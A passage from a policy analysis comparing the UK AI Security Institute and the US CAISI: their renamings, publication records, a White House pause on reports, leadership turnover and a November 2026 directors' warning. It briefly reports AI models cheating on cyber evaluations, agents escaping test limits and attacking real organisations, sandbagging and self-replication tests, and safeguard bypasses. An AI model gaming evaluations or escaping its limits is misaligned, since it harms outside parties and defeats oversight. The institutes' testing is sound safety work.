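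A more hopeful interpretation is that the new names protected the work from a change in politics. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the American change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. This argument seems strong, because an institute that grew out of a revoked Biden order kept its place in NIST and its main testing duties, and its defenders could now present it as Trump's own creation. NIST (2025) summarised the change for its advisory committee that June, emphasising the centre's work with industry and its continued place in the agency, and leaving out Lutnick's remarks about censorship.

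MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, lobbies for NIST funding and had a reason to present the change favourably. The institute might have survived even under its old name. Fortune reported that Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

The political explanation is weaker for Britain because the government that renamed the institute had recently promised to support and expand it. Any pressure probably came from abroad. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation, and both Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle announced the new name within days. He does not cite relations with Washington as a reason in any of his texts, but a minister would be unlikely to put that in writing, so the evidence for American pressure is almost entirely the timing.

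### The changes of 2026

Britain moved its institute in 2026 without renaming it or announcing a new remit. The Cabinet Office said the move was needed to drive the government's AI strategy and speed up the use of AI in public services, but did not mention the study of risks. The Institute for Government, a think tank, regretted the break-up of DSIT, whose creation it considered one of the few well-planned reorganisations of government.

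The reasons for the September 2026 order behind the American institute's third name had even less to do with testing. Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then ran a poll on social media, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of the vote. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, saw the new term as an attempt to improve the industry's public image. The order also gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the term to Congress, and that definition could later affect the centre's work.

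The centre's official duties barely changed with its new name. NIST's current list of six tasks differs from the June 2025 version only in replacing "AI" with "SI" and the agency's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". However, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

The task list also does not match how the centre is managed. In October, Reuters relayed a report that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The list still names that office as one of the outside bodies with which the centre coordinates.

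## What the institutes published before and after the renamings

In 2025 Peter Kyle promised that the British institute's work would continue under its new name, while critics feared that it would abandon research on harm to society. Publications are a useful check on both, because an institute that loses its staff or its permission to work on a subject will eventually stop publishing on it.

### Counting the British posts

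The British institute (UK AISI) announces many of its papers, tools and test results on its blog. It published 95 posts between 14 February 2024, a year before the renaming, and 26 October 2026. The table lists each post under one subject, judged from its title and summary. Posts about how to run evaluations count as methods, and posts about grants and partnerships count as news, whatever their subject. Criminal misuse has its own row because the government added it in 2025.

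| Main subject | Feb 2024–Feb 2025 (year before) | Feb 2025–Feb 2026 (year after) | Feb–Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Criminal misuse | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Several subjects | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Evaluation methods and tools | 6 | 6 | 7 |
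| Partnerships, grants and other news | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 39 |

Twenty-seven posts have no date, but the blog runs in chronological order, so they can be placed in the right column using the posts around them. Sorting the posts by subject is more debatable. The only cyber post from the year before the renaming is a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, which could just as well be classed as a post on methods. Only six posts that year dealt with a single danger, so reclassifying one of them changes a subject's share by about 17 percentage points.

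The institute went from about two posts a month to nearly five as its technical team grew, so more posts on a subject do not necessarily mean it became a higher priority. Each subject's share of posts is more informative. Loss of control and alignment made up two of the six single-subject posts in the year before the renaming, seven of 18 in the year after it, and 10 of 26 in 2026. Their share stayed between 33% and 39%, which fits Kyle's promise of continuity fairly well.

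The cyber row is the surprising one, because the institute published no posts devoted to cyber capabilities in the 12 months after the government put "Security" in its name, then published nine in about eight months. Several of the nine report on newly released models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than their predecessors. The institute would have had good reason to test these models under its old name too, and cybercrime had been on its list since 2023. Research takes time, though, so the new name may still have had a delayed effect.

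The blog poorly reflects the institute's work on chemistry and biology. Both of the 2026 posts on that subject appeared on 26 October, though the institute had been running a large biology testing programme for two years. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tests and can share those findings privately with ministers and companies. A subject with few posts in the table may therefore be sensitive rather than neglected.

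### Two years of security tests

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the fullest public account of that testing. It draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023.

In the cyber tests, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require an expert with more than ten years of experience. It also estimated how long a person would need to do the hardest tasks that models could complete unaided with a 50% success rate. This estimate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

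The biology tests compared models with experts with PhDs, who scored 38% on a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions. Models first beat that score in 2024, and by late 2025 the best exceeded it by up to 60%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, although they still struggled to complete some design tasks from start to finish.

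The institute also studied "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model, because a model that answers questions well may not help a beginner. It asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. Compared with those who had only the internet, those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, this would mean that a little over half succeeded with a model. The study did not measure whether the beginners could carry out the instructions in a laboratory.

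Experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier, but the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The Trends Report pools results from before and after the February 2025 renaming, which limits its use as evidence of what the renaming changed. It also does not compare named models or developers, so outsiders cannot tell which system produced which score. It does show that ten months after the renaming, the institute was reporting on self-replication and emotional dependence on AI as well as hacking and biology.

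The cyber figures soon became out of date. By May 2026 UK AISI was reporting that the length of tasks in its narrow cyber suite doubled every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It had also begun using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. By late March it had tested seven models on two such ranges. Claude Mythos Preview then did significantly better than earlier models in these simulations, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one. Progress at that speed would have pushed any testing body towards cyber work, regardless of its name.

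### Alignment research and the institute's own incident

The institute's alignment work grew after the renaming. In November 2025 it published evaluations of three Claude models for signs of misalignment, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. A month later it published a study of ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The Trends Report found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though there was no sign of models attempting self-replication unprompted.

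The institute also funded this research outside its own staff through grants. In February 2026 the Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. Funding alignment research a year after the institute supposedly turned from safety to security is good evidence of the government's intentions. The scientific value of the projects will take longer to judge. The researchers will publish much of the work under their own names, so a count of the institute's blog posts won't include it.

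In 2026 the institute's security and alignment work largely overlapped, because tests meant to measure hacking ability also produced evidence about whether models stay within their instructions. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It then disclosed the more serious problem that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install.

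The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published changes to its own security and described the work that remained. Disclosing its own failure shows some independence, although the institute would have had difficulty keeping quiet about an incident that affected outsiders.

### Persuasion and other effects on people

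The institute also continued its research on society. In September 2025 it published a large study of how people use chatbots to find political information, and whether the chatbots mislead them. In December *Science* published the institute's experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive. Manipulation and effects on democracy were on the institute's 2023 list, but the government's texts on the renaming included no specific plans for either.

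Both studies were large and may well have begun before February 2025, in which case they show only that the institute let its researchers finish them. The work from 2026 is stronger evidence. In April the institute reported that a user's phrasing affects how sycophantic a model's answer is. In June it released RealityTest, which measures in five languages whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. The institute also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI helps people with ordinary workplace tasks, and analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what people use agents for.

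The Trends Report found that more than a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, a topic that falls outside a strict focus on weapons and crime.

None of this contradicts Kyle's decision to drop bias. But the count cannot show how much bias research was cut, because no title or summary on the blog mentions bias or discrimination before or after the renaming. Most likely, the bias research planned in the 2023 policy paper never became much of a programme, though the institute may have done early work that it did not publish. Either way, Britain lost research that it might have had. Critics who expected social research as a whole to end were wrong.

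### What the American institute published

The American record is less complete and harder to date. NIST's list of the centre's news gives no dates, shows only the opening words of each item and omits at least one evaluation. The next table therefore covers only publications with an identifiable subject. It leaves out partnerships, meetings and an item on AI agents that could date from before or after the renaming. It includes a benchmark that Scale AI published under its agreement with the centre.

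| Main subject | June 2024–June 2025 (year before) | June 2025–early Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0 | 1 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 1 |
| Safeguards and model security | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 0 | 2 |
| Effects on people and society | 0 | 0 |
| Model tests on several or unspecified subjects | 2 | 4 |
| Standards, guidance and methods | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 17 |

The totals mean little because the numbers are so small and the second period is 50% longer than the first. The change in which models the centre wrote about is much clearer.

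In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share their findings. That autumn they tested two models before release, and they published reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The reports showed that companies would give government testers early access and that the testers could publish findings about a named product.

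NIST's lists contain no later report devoted to an American model. The centre has published five evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST warned that DeepSeek's weak security and censored answers could put developers, consumers and national security at risk. It described the evaluation as a response to the President's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

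A second evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July the British institute put the same model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The two results are compatible, because the American figure combines several kinds of ability. But the American centre has an official duty to compare American systems with those of adversaries, which is relevant to how much weight its estimate deserves.

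The two institutes have kept working together through both renamings and a change of government in each country. In July 2026 they published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. NIST called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

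Much of the centre's other output concerns how to measure AI well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance for evaluators, on the grounds that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. A companion document argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. Scores mean little without this kind of work. Because NIST's main business is measurement, the work would probably have been welcome there under any of the centre's names.

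The centre has started a standards initiative that aims to make AI agents secure when they act for their users and able to work with one another. It also studies how agents misbehave in tests. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* had four posts by June 2026, including two on models that cheat on evaluations, a topic close to the British research on cheating.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale published in October 2026, is weaker evidence of a new direction than its date suggests. The partnership behind it began in February 2025, four months before the American renaming, and the government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern.

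### The halt in American publication

In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The pause was to last while the government carried out the President's new order on AI testing. The centre would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

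The centre kept publishing some work after the reported halt, although accounts often make the halt sound complete. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and in November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST nevertheless posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the reported instruction, and the Kimi K3 evaluation followed in July. In October the centre issued guidance with the National Security Agency and other bodies on preparing for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

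The pause therefore seems to have applied mainly to reports on American models. The centre had apparently published none of those since December 2024, so the visible change was small. The loss may still be serious, because without the instruction the centre might have reported on the much more dangerous models of 2026, as its British counterpart did.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a 30 June letter from Budd, a Republican, to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing, but argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked that the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

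In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Censorship had been one of the main findings of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, and looking for "malign foreign influence" is still among the centre's official duties. Khanna's question suggests that even the evaluations that continued after the halt had become narrower.

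The administration has given no detailed public explanation of why the reports stopped. In June, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which does not address the question. The Associated Press sent the White House specific questions for the report that ABC News carried in November, and received only a general statement about American leadership.

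The Journal's sources suggested a reason. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The concern is legitimate, since an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and where its protections are weak, but it is a better argument for editing reports than for withholding them. The British institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities that spring but kept the details of its high-risk tests private.

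Outsiders know even less about the tests that the centre continues to run. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the details of those agreements from its website in May without explanation. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell how much testing the centre does.

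The testing rules are also secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

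## Reports of dismissals, departures and changes of leadership

Outsiders know about the US institute's leadership mostly from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials. These reports are usually reliable about events, because a false claim that a director has resigned is easy to disprove. They are much less reliable about motives, because the few people who know why a director left often have a reason to present the departure in a particular way.

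In the table below, "official" means a statement by a government department or its spokesperson. "On the record" means a named person spoke publicly, and "anonymous" means the reporter did not name the source.

| Date | Event in the United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly announces that she is leaving as director | On the record |
| 19 February 2025 | News of a plan to dismiss up to 500 NIST staff | Press reports, unconfirmed at the time |
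| April 2026 | Collin Burns becomes director and loses the post within days | Press reports; the reason is an allegation |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall becomes director | Press reports; the department confirmed his resignation in July |
| About April 2026 | The Commerce Secretary invites two White House officials to co-manage the centre | Anonymous |
| 20 July 2026 | News of Fall's resignation; NIST's director, Arvind Raman, becomes acting head | Official |
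| 12 October 2026 | News of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | Anonymous |
| 8 November 2026 | News that the White House has asked the centre's officials to report to it informally | Anonymous |

### The 2025 plan to dismiss probationary staff

Kelly announced her departure less than three weeks after President Trump took office. In a LinkedIn post, she wrote that no other group in the federal government could match the institute's technical skill. Her departure is weak evidence that anyone was trying to close the institute, because she had worked on the Biden order that Trump had just revoked, and new administrations usually replace their predecessors' appointees. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, so both NIST and the institute lacked a permanent head when the threat to their staff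 became public.

*AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) covers the threat of dismissals at NIST. Axios and Bloomberg had reported the day before that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. The targets were probationary employees, federal workers in the first year or so of a post, whom an agency can dismiss more easily than established staff. NIST and the Commerce Department had not answered Meyer's questions when the article appeared.

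The planned dismissals were based on length of service, so they put new bodies at greater risk than old ones. They came to about 15% of NIST's staff, but most of the institute's staff were still on probation. The institute received its first appropriation in March 2024, so almost everyone it had hired with that money was still in their first year in February 2025. Staff who had moved from other parts of NIST were probably safer. The NIST office that gave subsidies to semiconductor manufacturers was also new and equally exposed.

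The rule was also a poor way to choose which AI testers to keep, because an institute's newest recruits are often the people who have worked most recently with frontier models, and they would have lost their jobs first.

The plan does not show that the administration was hostile to AI safety, because the rule selected people by their start date. Many agencies were using the same approach as part of a cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk. Musk did have a conflict of interest, since his company xAI had not signed up to work with the institute, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had. But a campaign against one small team would probably not have covered recent recruits throughout NIST.

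The critics spoke to Meyer on the record, and each had a stake in the outcome. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, said the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security "immense". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for NIST's funding, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued more modestly that abolishing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. All three were describing what they feared from a reported plan, so their statements are not evidence of what happened.

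It is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs. The nearest official figures cover NIST's whole AI programme, which was the equivalent of 14 full-time staff short of its 81 posts in fiscal 2025. Each person dismissed at the end of February would have missed seven months of the fiscal year, reducing the total by about 0.6 of a full-time post. As a rough estimate, if every post had been full until then and dismissals on that date explained the entire shortfall, about 24 people across the programme would have lost their jobs.

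The real number of dismissals was probably much lower than 24, because some posts must already have been vacant and some people must have resigned. The estimate would be too low only if many of the dismissals came later in the year. It also covers the whole AI programme, so the institute might have lost nobody. If most of the 24 worked there, however, it would have lost a large part of a staff of a few dozen.

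The institute survived, although Meyer had thought it seemed "effectively done for". The Commerce Department renamed it and gave it new tasks in June 2025. Later that year the institute published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, so it must have kept, or quickly replaced, enough technical staff to do that work. The plan still showed how little job security new staff had, because a rule written for the whole civil service could have emptied the institute without anyone deciding that the country no longer needed it.

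### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and was fired within days, reportedly because he had worked for the company. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November confirms the hiring and firing but does not name him or give a reason.

If that was the reason, it is odd that he got the job at all, because the people who chose him would have known where he had worked. More likely, somebody who had not taken part in the choice objected afterwards and had the power to reverse it. This is an inference, but it fits a later White House complaint about poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

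It is reasonable to worry about a director who recently worked for a company whose models the centre tests. He might favour his old colleagues, or treat them harshly to prove that he does not, and he might still own shares. Governments usually manage such conflicts by requiring officials to sell shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. The US institute had already accepted this kind of risk when it made Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, its head of AI safety. A ban that applied only to Anthropic would look more like a dispute with one company than a rule about conflicts.

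Fall, who took over the same month, had a very different background. He was already an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He had plenty of experience running large government research programmes, but none of the posts Bennet lists involved testing AI models.

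Fall resigned after about three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Axios on 20 July, and a separate statement from the spokesperson Kristen Eichamer named Raman as acting head. The explanation for the resignation is less certain. An unnamed department official said that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, treated the resignation as the loss of a permanent leader at a delicate time for federal policy.

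The department had an obvious interest in describing Fall as an interim director, because losing an interim director after three months is much less embarrassing than losing a permanent one. Some evidence supports that description. Raman had reportedly been assessing candidates for several weeks, so the department knew it would need somebody. Fall had also stepped in at short notice after Burns, as a caretaker might. But the department had no successor ready when Fall left.

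Commerce officials expected to name a new director within weeks. Nearly 16 weeks later, the centre still had no permanent head, and Raman was doing the job while running the rest of NIST, most of which the administration wants to shrink. An acting head can approve routine work, but may find it harder to recruit senior researchers, negotiate with companies or resist instructions from elsewhere in government.

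### The move towards the White House

Around April, the month Burns lost his job and Fall took over, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. Reuters, relaying an October report by The Information, attributed this account of the invitation to a senior Commerce official. If the account is right, the White House was already helping to manage the centre in June, when Cairncross and other officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

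According to the October report, a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, whom the report did not name, to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department. The centre has perhaps a few dozen staff, so the three could be most of its senior management.

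Neither anonymous source was neutral about who should run the centre, and each gave an account that suited their employer. The Commerce official presented the White House's role as something Lutnick had offered, which sounds better than the department losing control. The White House official blamed the department for poor coordination, which made the transfer look like a way to fix the problem. Neither account is necessarily false.

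The Associated Press story followed on 8 November. Two former government officials told its reporter that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The story also mentions departures from the centre, but gives no names or numbers.

These former officials may well have been unhappy with the changes, and they were describing conversations inside a government they had left. But their claim broadly agrees with that of the serving White House official, who wanted to defend the move, so the event they describe probably happened. It is unclear whether the three officials have formally changed jobs, or whether the informal arrangement replaced that plan.

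Some critics fear that the White House will now soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages the AI programme at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in such powerful institutions. Her organisation has an interest in the centre's standing, having campaigned for its funding, but its argument does not depend on that interest, because a testing body is useful to the public only if it can report that a popular or politically favoured product is dangerous.

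An informal reporting line would make it harder for Congress to know which official was responsible for the centre's findings than a formal transfer would. Staff could still be listed on NIST's organisation chart while taking instructions from somebody else. If a report were never published, Congress might struggle to find out who had stopped it.

Other people quoted by the Associated Press hope that the connection will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their hope is reasonable, because Kratsios and Cairncross can take a warning directly to the President, while a good evaluation from a technical team deep inside the Commerce Department may never be read by anyone with power. The centre's staff need to work with the White House in any case, because the centre has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

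The evidence so far supports the first group more. Officials have stopped some publications, although there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. The extra $16 million is still only a request, which the administration made to Congress in April 2026. Agencies prepare such requests months in advance, so this one probably began before Lutnick's invitation and is weak evidence of what White House management achieves.

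By November the White House had also missed some chances to give the centre a larger role. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration had not explained who would check that they kept to it, and the centre would have been a natural choice. In October he made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar" to coordinate federal work on AI. He has also set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The centre could gain influence as a result, or become one of several bodies competing for the President's attention.

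### Three British prime ministers

Britain changed its prime minister in the same week that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was the third the UK institute had served under since 2023. The table lists the publicly named directors for each period.

| Time | Prime Minister | Director |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Conservative | Ollie Ilott, of the taskforce |
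| Early 2026 | Keir Starmer, Labour | Adam Beaumont, interim |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham, Labour | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |

The idea for the institute came from Sunak's circle, and partly from the industry. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He has an interest in showing that he acted early on a serious warning, and the companies benefited when a friendly government set up a voluntary testing body. Labour, which won the election in July 2024, promised to expand the institute rather than treat it as its opponents' project.

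One reason may be that Labour, like every other party, had not campaigned against the institute, which could not impose costs on businesses and was cheap by government standards. Ministers would also have found it hard to replace. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents.

Jade Leung, who in May 2026 was both the institute's chief technology officer and Starmer's adviser on AI, stayed in both jobs for about two months under Burnham. She stepped back from them in September, and the Cabinet Office gave "personal circumstances" as the reason. Burnham praised her work, and she remained as vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. She also took up a part-time visiting fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Although official announcements of departures are nearly always polite,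 her continuing role supports the stated reason, because a government that had lost confidence in her would have been unlikely to offer her two more posts.

Her double role helped the institute get the Prime Minister's attention, but it also made that connection depend on her. When she left, the government said only that it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

The institute has changed directors more often than one would expect from the politics. Beaumont was an interim director, and the institute was still looking for a permanent one in June 2026. By the end of November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. It is unclear when either took up the post, or how this arrangement relates to the advertised plan for a director and a chief research officer to lead the institute jointly.

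The UK institute also spent part of 2026 under temporary leadership, yet it published more than ever that year. A leadership vacancy alone does not stop a testing body from working, but it does more damage when the staff are also new, the budget is small and another part of government wants control.

Changes of government have tested the British institute less severely than the American one. Britain's only change of party brought in a government that supported the institute, and the move from Starmer to Burnham was a change of leader within the same party. A government that came to power promising to scrap the institute would be a much harder test. The US institute has already survived something close to that. The Commerce Department had set it up to help carry out an executive order, which the president who took office in 2025 revoked.

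Burnham has moved both the institute and AI policy closer to the centre of government. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, science and trade. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, describes these changes. Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. If the government responds by giving companies a legal duty to cooperate, the institute would no longer depend on their goodwill, which could affect it more than any change of director.

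Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had sat on the taskforce's first advisory board. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a lot of AI research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford planned to keep his public post while working for Anthropic, whereas Burns reportedly lost a public post over an Anthropic job he had already left. The comparison is loose because the agency is separate from the institute and doesn't test Anthropic's models.

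### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development. The next day Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Downing Street published the whole letter that afternoon. The AI Security Institute also posted it on its blog.

The directors told Burnham that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by the MP who had asked the question (Byrne, 2026), reproduces a passage in which they expressed this uncertainty about recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

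They believed that if development continued on its present course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and the resulting harm could be significant. They again described themselves as highly uncertain. They were firmer about current safety techniques, writing that these have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

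The institute's cyber tests provide the most concrete evidence. In its Trends Report, the institute said the length of cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Over a year, task length grows about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

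The letter's account of the cyber trend is better supported than its warning about control. The institute measured the trend itself, with tests it has run for years. The warning is a judgement about the future based on much thinner evidence, and the directors carefully presented it as such. A rapid rise in AI's ability to complete hacking tasks also doesn't establish that AI can carry out AI research without people.

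Some of that caution disappeared when the letter reached the public. Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Several reports also repeated the remark that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed it to the letter, but ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) attributed it to Burnham. News readers could easily have thought the institute was more certain than it was.

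Burnham also claimed that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count came from reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, not from the institute's tests. It may partly reflect better detection or more willingness to report attacks, especially after the widely publicised attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

Burnham had political reasons to welcome the letter. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit that November. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. His principles for the compact include independent verification of AI development, which would probably mean more work for the institute, so its directors had an institutional interest in the same policy. But they also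 admitted that existing safety techniques, which their institute has spent years studying and funding, might fail.

The letter is good evidence that the institute has access to the Prime Minister and that he wants to use its work. Burnham received an alarming technical assessment and made it public within a day. Meanwhile, the American centre, which was also moving closer to its head of government, had apparently published no report devoted to an American model for almost two years. A testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings, but much depends on what those leaders want people to hear. In this case the directors' warning supported Burnham's plans, so the institute's independence will be easier to judge when it has a finding that a prime minister would rather not publish.

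## Comparison with other countries' institutes

The British and American institutes started in the same month with similar duties, but by late 2026 the British one was much more secure. Comparing them with institutes elsewhere can help test explanations for the difference.

Empty cells in the table are gaps in the comparison, and the governments concerned may well have published figures that would fill them.

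| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Latest yearly budget | Staff | Change of name or remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023 | Government decision, no statute | £60 million for 2026–27, before the additional £120 million | About 200 | "Security" replaced "Safety" in February 2025; bias dropped |
| US institute | November 2023 | NIST's general powers, no statute of its own | Up to $10 million | | New names in June 2025 and autumn 2026; more emphasis on security and competition |
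| Canada | November 2024 | Office in a government department, no statute | About C$10 million on average, before new money in June 2026 | | Same name in July 2026 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Government decision; part of a public technology agency | | | |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a public research institute; AI Basic Act since January 2026 | | | |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Government designation of a university centre | | | |
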